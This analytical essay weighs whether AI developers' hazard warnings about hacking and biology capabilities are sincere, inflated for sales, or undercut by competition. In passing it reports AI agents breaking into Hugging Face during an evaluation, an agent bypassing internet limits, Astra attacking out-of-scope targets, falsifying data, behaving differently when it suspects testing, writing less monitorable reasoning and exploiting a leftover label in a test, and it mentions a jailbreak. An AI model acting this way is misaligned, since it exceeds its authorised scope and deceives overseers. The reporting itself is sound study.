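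The developers accept much of this objection. Both say patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck, and they are moving money and tools towards patching. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and Patch the Planet's experts check findings and patches before passing them to maintainers. The companies can also argue that the flaws existed before anyone reported them, and that each patch permanently protects everyone who installs it.

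This reply is convincing for organisations that maintain their own software. Claude Security customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers fixing their own code. The reply is less convincing for volunteer projects. Research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited by OpenAI, found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. More reports of flaws won't make such a project safer unless someone has time to act on them.

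### Whether the argument carries over to biology

In the GPT-5.5 launch post, OpenAI's argument for equipping defenders covers only software. A developer can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines, whereas a vaccine needs development, safety trials and manufacture before health workers can give it to people one at a time. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Anthropic expects rivals to catch up in hacking within 6 to 12 months. That is enough time for thousands of patches, but a head start of the same length in biology would barely be enough for one vaccine.

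The benefits also differ in kind. When a model finds a software flaw, the fix removes the weakness an attacker would have used. Helping a company design a cancer drug may bring a great benefit, but it gives no protection against a biological weapon. A protocol score can still belong in both a launch post and a risk report, because the ability is useful and dangerous, but the argument that using the ability for good also reduces the danger doesn't apply.

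Anthropic replies that it expects abilities in many other fields to help both attackers and defenders, and that Glasswing has taught it how to respond, but it does not explain how defenders in biology would keep pace. In practice, both companies are more cautious than the argument about speed suggests, as their restrictions on GPT-Rosalind and on protein design show. Vetting may be justified in biology even if defenders can't outpace attackers there, because it lets researchers use the model while making it harder for others to misuse it.

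### Whether restricted access rewards a high hazard score

Trusted access also turns a dangerous ability into a product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to control the most capable hacking models while still making money from them, and notes that it gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. A high hazard score can help with sales, because a bank may take it as a sign that the model is powerful and that attackers may soon have something similar. A developer therefore has a financial interest in the score even if it never exaggerates the danger to attract attention, as developers are commonly accused of doing.

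Prices are weak evidence of such an interest. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced lower prices for GPT-5.5, $5 and $30, but higher ones for GPT-5.5 Pro, $30 and $180, even though GPT-5.5 Pro has no comparable limits on who can buy it. Mythos Preview's high price may therefore reflect the cost of running a large model more than the value of exclusivity.

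A high hazard rating is also expensive for the developer. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra needed stronger safeguards because of its Critical rating, and a restricted model has fewer potential customers. The companies can point to their subsidies as well. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, while OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). But credits can be used only on the company's own models, and some recipients will probably become paying customers.

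OpenAI responds to the complaint about gatekeeping that it uses objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and does not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it sets the criteria and decides on each application. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose the users and check the results without gaining from a high score. For now, the US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations of its policies.

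## The view that the warning is advertising

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling buyers that the model is powerful. If a model can break into a bank, other banks will want to use it to check their own systems, and investors will want a share of the company that built it. Some critics say only that warnings attract customers and investors. Others accuse developers of exaggerating the danger for that purpose, and outside tests can support or weaken that accusation.

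### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations in bulk, and instead released a version less than a tenth of the size in February and larger ones over the following months. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

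GPT-2 has since become a standard example of a false alarm, but it is a poor example of advertising, because in February 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no language model for sale. The attention may have helped OpenAI raise money, since Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, but the size of that effect is unknown. The Brown copy is relevant to later disputes because it confirmed the capability without confirming the danger. Gokaslan and Cohen showed that outsiders could reproduce the ability OpenAI had described, yet the harm OpenAI feared had still not appeared by November.

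In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, named a related pattern "criti-hype". Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice* that criti-hype is criticism that takes developers' extravagant claims at face value and so promotes the technology it attacks. Vice later discussed Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, in a podcast about AI doom, and remarked that predictions of doom come from people who are selling something.

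Vinsel was complaining about outside critics. When a developer issues the warning itself, it supplies both the capability claim and the criticism, so a reporter who repeats the warning also spreads the claim. In 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel added that critical researchers prefer to study hyped technologies that are not yet causing harm. That objection would have been fair to raise against much of the alarm about GPT-2, but it is weaker against alarm about models that have already found thousands of real software flaws.

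### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said it would not release the model to the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Later that month, Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays Business Insider's account, reports that he compared Anthropic to a company that has built a bomb, says it was about to drop it on you, and will sell you a shelter for $100 million if it picks you as a customer. The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was for free credits.

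Altman also said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify it. But he conceded that some of the justifications are real, that there will be legitimate safety concerns, and that some very dangerous models will need to be released differently. So he was disputing how Anthropic used the danger more than whether it existed.

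Altman sells a competing product and has issued such warnings himself. *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic*, in Punto Informatico, notes that he has signed letters about the threat of human extinction and testified to Congress on the need for regulation. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but critics without a rival model are more credible.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, and companies with such valuations have to convince people that they own an extraordinarily powerful technology. He says talk of doomsday helps them do that, "intentional or not". He is writing about human extinction from AI in general, but his reasoning applies equally well to a hacking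 score.

The technology writer Om Malik objects to the model's name. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), on his blog On my Om, he explains that the ancient Greeks used "mythos" for a story people received and did not verify. He takes the name as an instruction to believe Anthropic without asking for the safety tests or benchmarks. However, a government body published its own tests within about a week of the announcement.

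### What could separate a warning from a sales pitch

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, but its conduct can provide some evidence. Suppose a company restricts a model. Let m be the value of the publicity, c the cost of the restriction, and h the harm to itself and others that the company expects to avoid if it believes its own warning. A company that doesn't believe the warning will restrict the model only if m is greater than c. One that does believe it will restrict the model if m + h is greater than c. The restriction therefore tells the two apart only if

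m < c < m + h

A restriction is evidence that a company's warning is sincere only if the company loses more from the restriction than it gains from the publicity. Otherwise, a cynical company would adopt it too.

If outside testers can reproduce the ability, the developer at least has not made it up. A company that believes its warning should also give much the same account to customers, officials and investors, and in private.

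### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

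OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and several accounts of AISI's tests on the two models followed. Their figures do not match:

| Account | Model | Expert tasks, single attempt | Network attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, by mid-April | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's system card, 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 1 of 10 |
| AISI, 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
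| AISI, 30 April | Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | – | 6 of 10 |

The figures for 30 April come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the last two rows from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Part of the confusion comes from the scoring. In the system card, OpenAI leads with a pass@5 score of 90.5% ± 12.9 for GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. AISI's own posts give the average success rate of a single attempt. The same figure, 71.4%, is the pass@5 score of the older GPT-5.4 in the card and the single-attempt score of GPT-5.5 in AISI's April post.

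The remaining differences are small. The percentages fit a set of 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each, and the card's margins are about the size of a 95% confidence interval for 21 tasks. If so, the rise in GPT-5.5's single-attempt score from 66.7% to 71.4% is five more successes in 105 attempts, and Mythos Preview's drop from 73% to 68.6% is about five fewer. These shifts reversed the order of the two models within a week, which is a good reason to ignore the order.

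The network results are even less precise. A model that completes the attack in 20% of attempts would score 1, 2 or 3 out of 10 about 77% of the time, so GPT-5.5 could have produced all three of its results without any change in ability. The version of the model may also matter. For the card, AISI tested a version that OpenAI called representative of the one it would launch, and another that refused fewer hacking requests. AISI attributes the improvement in Mythos Preview to a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) but doesn't explain the improvement in GPT-5.5. If the models were equally good, even the gap between 6 and 3 out of 10 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview had one clearer success when it completed a second network attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

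### How far outside testing supports the warning

AISI has no model to sell, and its results make it hard to argue that Anthropic made up the ability. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the software developer Willison (2026) concluded that the results support Anthropic's claims. AISI also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded its earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Under a tight compute limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

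AISI's tests support a narrower claim than the one people may have heard in the announcement. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to them. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who paid for more might do better than the tests show.

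If GPT-5.5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos Preview looks excessive, because OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available and added that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user. The Decoder wrote that AISI's results suggest Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

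But on ExploitBench, a benchmark written by people who don't work for Anthropic, Mythos Preview completed 18 browser attacks and GPT-5.5 completed none in the main test. Anthropic was most worried about this ability. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5 also doesn't prove that the release was safe. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The contrast between the two releases may reflect OpenAI's tolerance for risk as much as any exaggeration by Anthropic.

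### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Mythos Preview, from general sale for about two months. This would be good evidence that its warning was sincere if it could otherwise have served those customers. The Decoder mentions the suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a wide release. If so, withholding the model lost it little revenue, and even modest publicity would have been worth more than the lost sales. Anthropic has published nothing that settles whether it had enough computing power.

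The warning later harmed Anthropic in a way the company did not choose. In June, it took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them because the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic's warning about Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".

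A company that wanted only publicity would hardly have wanted the ban. Still, the loss is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that Anthropic expected it when it issued the warning. The government also scrutinized Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which had to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. Restrictions that also affect competitors do less damage to the company that caused them. Two weeks after the ban, the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders again.

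OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 are more impressive as costs, because they delayed its own products while competitors kept working:

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that the model was Critical in hacking |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models close to release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | A review of safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
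| Late September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on internet access during training |
| October | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Reuters reported the first of these in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, and OpenAI describes the August training pauses in *Path to Astra*. The Press Trust of India covered the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Wall Street Journal revealed the shelved release, and Reuters relayed its report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

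Most of these steps followed incidents that OpenAI could not ignore. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. After that, carrying on as usual could have brought lawsuits or new regulation, so OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it seems. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault would also have bothered paying customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The shelved release is therefore good evidence that OpenAI is serious about controlling its agents, but little evidence of whether it believes its own hacking scores. The 7 August pause is better evidence on that point, because OpenAI based it on what the model might be able to do.

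OpenAI has also adopted the practice that Altman mocked. About two weeks after his remark, it opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders only, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In September it released Astra, its first Critical model, and reserved the most dangerous hacking features for vetted users. Altman can point to his earlier concession that some models would need a different kind of release, but OpenAI's restrictions still weaken the idea that restricted access was just Anthropic's marketing trick. By September such restrictions were no longer novel and probably earned OpenAI less publicity than Anthropic had received in April, so OpenAI's decision is slightly better evidence of a real hazard than Anthropic's.

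### What different audiences hear

Anthropic's warnings have been fairly consistent across audiences. If Sacks's account is right, officials in Washington heard much the same warning in April as customers and the press did. In July, Anthropic also took its worries about AI to television viewers, with a commercial during a World Cup quarter-final. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes the commercial, which opens with a burning house and cuts to a cemetery after a voice asks who will hit the brakes if necessary. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions".

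The commercial shows the limit of consistency as a test, because it is an advertisement and still presents the danger much as Anthropic presents it elsewhere. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman mocks Anthropic's ‘hard questions’ campaign*, Anthropic based the film on a survey of 52,000 Americans and feedback from more than 81,000 Claude users. Anthropic therefore knew that people already had these fears, and it was offering itself as the company that takes them seriously. This sales pitch differs from Altman's bomb shelter because it promotes the company's character more than the power of a model. Altman wrote that he had thought the film was satire, and complained that Anthropic welcomes hard questions only from people it considers worthy of access.

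Private conduct is more informative than public statements, though outsiders seldom see it. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report of 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is accurate, the fear of cyberattacks is more than marketing. But the evidence is second-hand, and executives who tell a reporter about their private fears may have their own reasons for doing so.

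Employees who leave have less to gain from advertising the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Serazio that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so his departure probably cost him money. His testimony is evidence that his colleagues are sincere, but it concerns superintelligence and doesn't show that the company describes any particular hacking score fairly.

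### When a true warning also sells

AISI's tests may have helped Anthropic's business. Willison relays Drew Breunig's observation that, in AISI's report, the model did better the more tokens AISI used. If that continues, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, one attempt using 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before discounts, depending on how many of the tokens the model wrote. An organisation that accepts Breunig's argument has a reason to pay for many such attempts, even if Anthropic never thought about marketing.

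Serazio's version of the claim is hard to refute because, if a warning sells whether or not the company means it to, no outside test, pause or resignation can count against it. But he offers no sales figures, and his own research gives some reason for doubt. In more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, he found themes of efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies that pay to reach the general public seem mostly to promise convenience, and Anthropic's cemetery is unusual. Fear may work better on banks and governments, which have systems to defend.

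The charge of exaggeration has held up less well, because outsiders reproduced much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview's abilities and OpenAI later imposed similar restrictions. It is still unclear whether Anthropic would have issued the same warning, as prominently, if it had been bad for business. A hospital deciding whether to install updates sooner does not need to know, because AISI has shown that weakly defended networks are at risk, but a government has more reason to know, because it must decide how far to trust findings that only Anthropic can see.

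## The view that the achievement crowds out the warning

Critics on the opposite side accept that the danger is real and complain that developers do too little about it. A developer that acts on a warning releases later, turns customers away and looks weaker beside its rivals, while one that celebrates the same score gains users and investors. Competition therefore encourages developers to treat a score as good news, even when nobody is lying.

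The science table in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra has dashes instead of scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on three benchmarks. OpenAI explains in a footnote that these models refuse most of the questions. Anthropic restricts some biology uses of its public models because of the danger, and in a rival's table that caution looks like a missing result.

This complaint is easy to confuse with "safetywashing", a term that Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues brought into the research literature with *Safetywashing* (2024). They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Dangerous-capability scores also rise with general ability, but a higher score means more danger. The complaint here is that a developer takes credit for such a score and neglects the danger it reveals.

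### What launch posts leave out

A developer runs far more tests than fit in a launch post, and its choice of which results to publish can flatter a model even if every number is correct. If two models are equally good at 20 benchmarks, each will score higher on about ten by chance, and its developer could publish only those. OpenAI did not publish only the results where Astra led, since its tables include an overall intelligence index on which Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points.

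In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, Gooding objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its portrayal of Astra as much better behaved. The announcement calls Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model" and cites the company's own test, in which Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time.

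Gooding is right about the omission. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention AISI or Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, although the system card summarises tests by both. When AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI could not yet say how much this affected its behaviour.

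But OpenAI also left out favorable outside results. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a research task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI saw no sabotage of AI safety research. A company that wanted only flattering outside results could have included these. Apollo warned against reading much into its low rates, because it had only three days and Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting.

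The post includes some bad news, such as the Critical rating and a decline in how well people can monitor Astra's written reasoning. But its account of the decline is milder than the evidence in the card. In the post, OpenAI attributes the finding to tests in which Astra was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. The card also reports a decline in tests without that request, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. Someone who read only the post could conclude that Astra is harder to monitor only when it is asked to evade monitoring.

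On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI could have advertised its model's 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, but the launch post has no biological-risk scores. Competition evidently doesn't lead companies to advertise every high score. OpenAI may have judged that virology would frighten more customers than it attracted, or it may have kept such results for the system card.

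### Whether developers try harder for the advertised score

Another suspicion is that developers use a stronger set-up to test a model for the launch post than to assess its risks. The two documents for Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a rough check. Anthropic advertised a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, or 82.0% with parallel attempts. The risk checkpoint covers only the 45 hardest problems and used ordinary attempts. The model fell about two problems short of the threshold.

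The stronger set-up solved about 24 more of the benchmark's 500 problems. At 77.2%, the model left about 114 problems unsolved, about 25 of them in the hard set. If the extra fixes had been spread evenly across the unsolved problems, about five would have been hard ones. The actual number was probably lower, but two or three would have been enough to cross the checkpoint's threshold. Whether the model crossed it therefore probably depended on which set-up Anthropic used, though the result made little practical difference.

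In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies don't bring out their models' full abilities and usually don't explain why a model with strong results is still safe. Readers can check the second charge by looking for the explanation in the reports. The first is much harder to check, because a developer would have to publish results from the same risk test under both its everyday settings and its best ones. Without such pairs of results, outsiders can't tell how common uneven elicitation is.

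With Astra, OpenAI did close to the opposite. It put hacking results from runs without production safeguards in both documents. On a set of 60 biology questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. OpenAI could have reported 63.3%, well below the 80% threshold, but it counted the refusals as correct, reported 90.0% and treated the threshold as crossed. That may slightly overstate Astra's ability, but if it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would still have scored about 86%.

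### Thresholds that change as models get close

A developer can also avoid a warning by changing the line that triggers it. OpenAI's biology tests are a good place to look, because the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 and the Astra card of September cover many of the same ones:

| Test | Threshold or baseline in April | Threshold in September | Astra's score (refusals counted as correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
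| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1%, the median expert | 31%, the estimated 80th percentile | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54%, described as a consensus | 54%, described as the 80th percentile | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Unwritten knowledge | 80%, a consensus | 80%, a consensus | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, the 80th percentile | 36.4%, the 80th percentile | 48.4% (63.5%) |
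| Protein binding | 50% | 30% | 0.0% |

One line went up, one came down, and one kept its value but was described differently. These changes didn't alter any result, because Astra was far from both lines that moved. But one of the two descriptions of the 54% must be wrong or incomplete, so a reader can't tell how good an expert the model has to match.

OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because it believes they are saturated or close to it. A critic could object that OpenAI drops tests once the results are worrying, but it kept the High classification, so dropping these tests would not by itself remove any safeguards. It also retired the protein-binding test, which Astra had failed completely. Some unfinished versions of the model had used a label that OpenAI left in the test environment to work out that only one candidate binds in each problem.

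The thresholds to watch now are those for Critical capability in biology. OpenAI has four tests for it, three of them new, and Astra scores below the threshold on all four. It came closest on a test developed by Dyno Therapeutics, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them as it learns more. That is reasonable for new tests, but it also lets the company raise a threshold just before a model crosses it. Because the figures are public, outsiders could see that happen.

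Anthropic provides a clearer case. Its old framework had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. In September 2025, Anthropic still had to argue that Sonnet 4.5 hadn't reached it, and five months later it dropped the threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the only remaining threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model could replace a junior researcher long before it reached that threshold.

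Anthropic had attached to the lower threshold a promise to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company now recommends that the whole industry produce a strong argument of this kind, but does not commit itself to producing one.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the framework behind its AI Safety Levels. It published this version on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 does not include that promise.

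Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could help, but stronger models are out by the time a trial ends. The second reason is that governments have acted slowly, and the third is that one company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

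Worry about competitors is behind all three. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

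How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its word.

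Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also relay Anthropic's argument that a developer has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold if crossing it triggers a pause or very burdensome safeguards. On this argument, milder consequences should lead to more honest declarations.

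That argument is plausible, but a declaration that requires less of the developer also protects the public less. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release would cause less alarm than a pause. Anthropic has tried to compensate with regular Risk Reports, which explain its reasons for going ahead, and with a published list of safety goals. But it sets those goals and judges its own progress on them, and outside review of the reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

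The new RSP is the best evidence for the view that competition crowds out warnings, because in it Anthropic names competition as a reason for promising less. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic responds to a warning. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and six weeks later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Version 3.0 has no hacking threshold, and it drops the old policy's reference to hacking as an ability under assessment. To its credit, Anthropic therefore restricted the model without a published rule requiring it to, but outsiders have no rule to hold it to next time.

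### Late and missing risk reports

A warning is also less useful if it comes after people have started using the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, but its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

The examples from 2026 are milder. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-5.5 and Astra on launch day. But it added an important caution to the Astra card six days later, writing that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 came out days after the system card. Under the new RSP, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so a model released just after one may have only its system card for six months.

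None of these delays proves a motive. Safety teams may be overworked, and testing may continue after a launch date that someone else set. To show that developers deliberately delay bad news, a critic would need to compare how long they take to publish worrying reports with how long they take to publish reassuring ones, and a handful of cases is too few for that comparison.

Missing reports are a bigger problem than late ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests in biology, hacking and automated AI research. xAI described tests in biology and hacking but did not classify the results under a safety framework. Meta mentioned tests on weapons but gave no details of their scope or method. The institute found no mention of tests in any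 of the three areas for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Critics can catch OpenAI and Anthropic in inconsistencies because the two companies publish enough detail to compare. A developer that publishes nothing avoids this criticism, which affects how fair the criticism is. If a developer's reputation depends on how many faults outsiders find, its safest choice is to publish little.

### What the warnings have changed

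Developers can reply that their risk ratings have had consequences. Anthropic built its weapons filters to meet its own ASL-3 standard, switched the safeguards on in May 2025 and credits the RSP with pushing it to do so. Astra's Critical rating required OpenAI to protect the model even inside the company by encrypting copies, monitoring all tool use and halting any work that didn't comply. OpenAI also warns customers in the launch post that the safety checks can interrupt legitimate work, an inconvenience it would not add to its best product if it cared only about the achievement.

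The companies also say that their tests may miss something. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do, and outside testers add similar cautions. AISI noted in December that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve on its results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Such a caution is honest, but a developer gives up nothing by including it, and readers can't learn from it whether the true ability is slightly higher or several times higher. The filters and access limits are better evidence, since developers spend money and lose customers by imposing them.

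Most of these measures limit how people can use a finished model. Far fewer have slowed the work on the next one, and the delays have been short. After OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by about mid-November, judging by the dates in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the new model had stricter safeguards on high-risk hacking help and that wider access required extra vetting. A delay of several weeks could mean that competition limits how long a company can wait, but it could also mean that the engineers had fixed the fault.

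## What a score shows about harm and benefit outside the test

On a sceptical view, a higher score alone doesn't show that a model is more dangerous or more useful, because nobody has established how well the tests predict what people can do with a model in a laboratory or against a real network. The disputes over advertising and neglected warnings mostly assume that it shows both. The case for scepticism is strongest in biology.

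### What biological-risk tests can rule out

Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), covered the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had improved so fast that most of the public question sets were close to saturated. A low score on such questions is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but Ho and Berg call a high score "highly ambiguous".

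Someone intending harm needs practical skill and a well-equipped laboratory as well as knowledge, and the tests barely cover the skill or the laboratory. Some questions may even test for knowledge that such a person doesn't need. The protocols in ProtocolQA, for instance, are published, so a real user could look up the correct version.

Other tests are hard to interpret because developers publish little about them. In a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan, Anthropic set one threshold at five times the performance of the internet-only group. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell what this meant because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible scores.

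They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Both conclusions can be right, because taking a precaution requires weaker evidence than claiming that the danger exists.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

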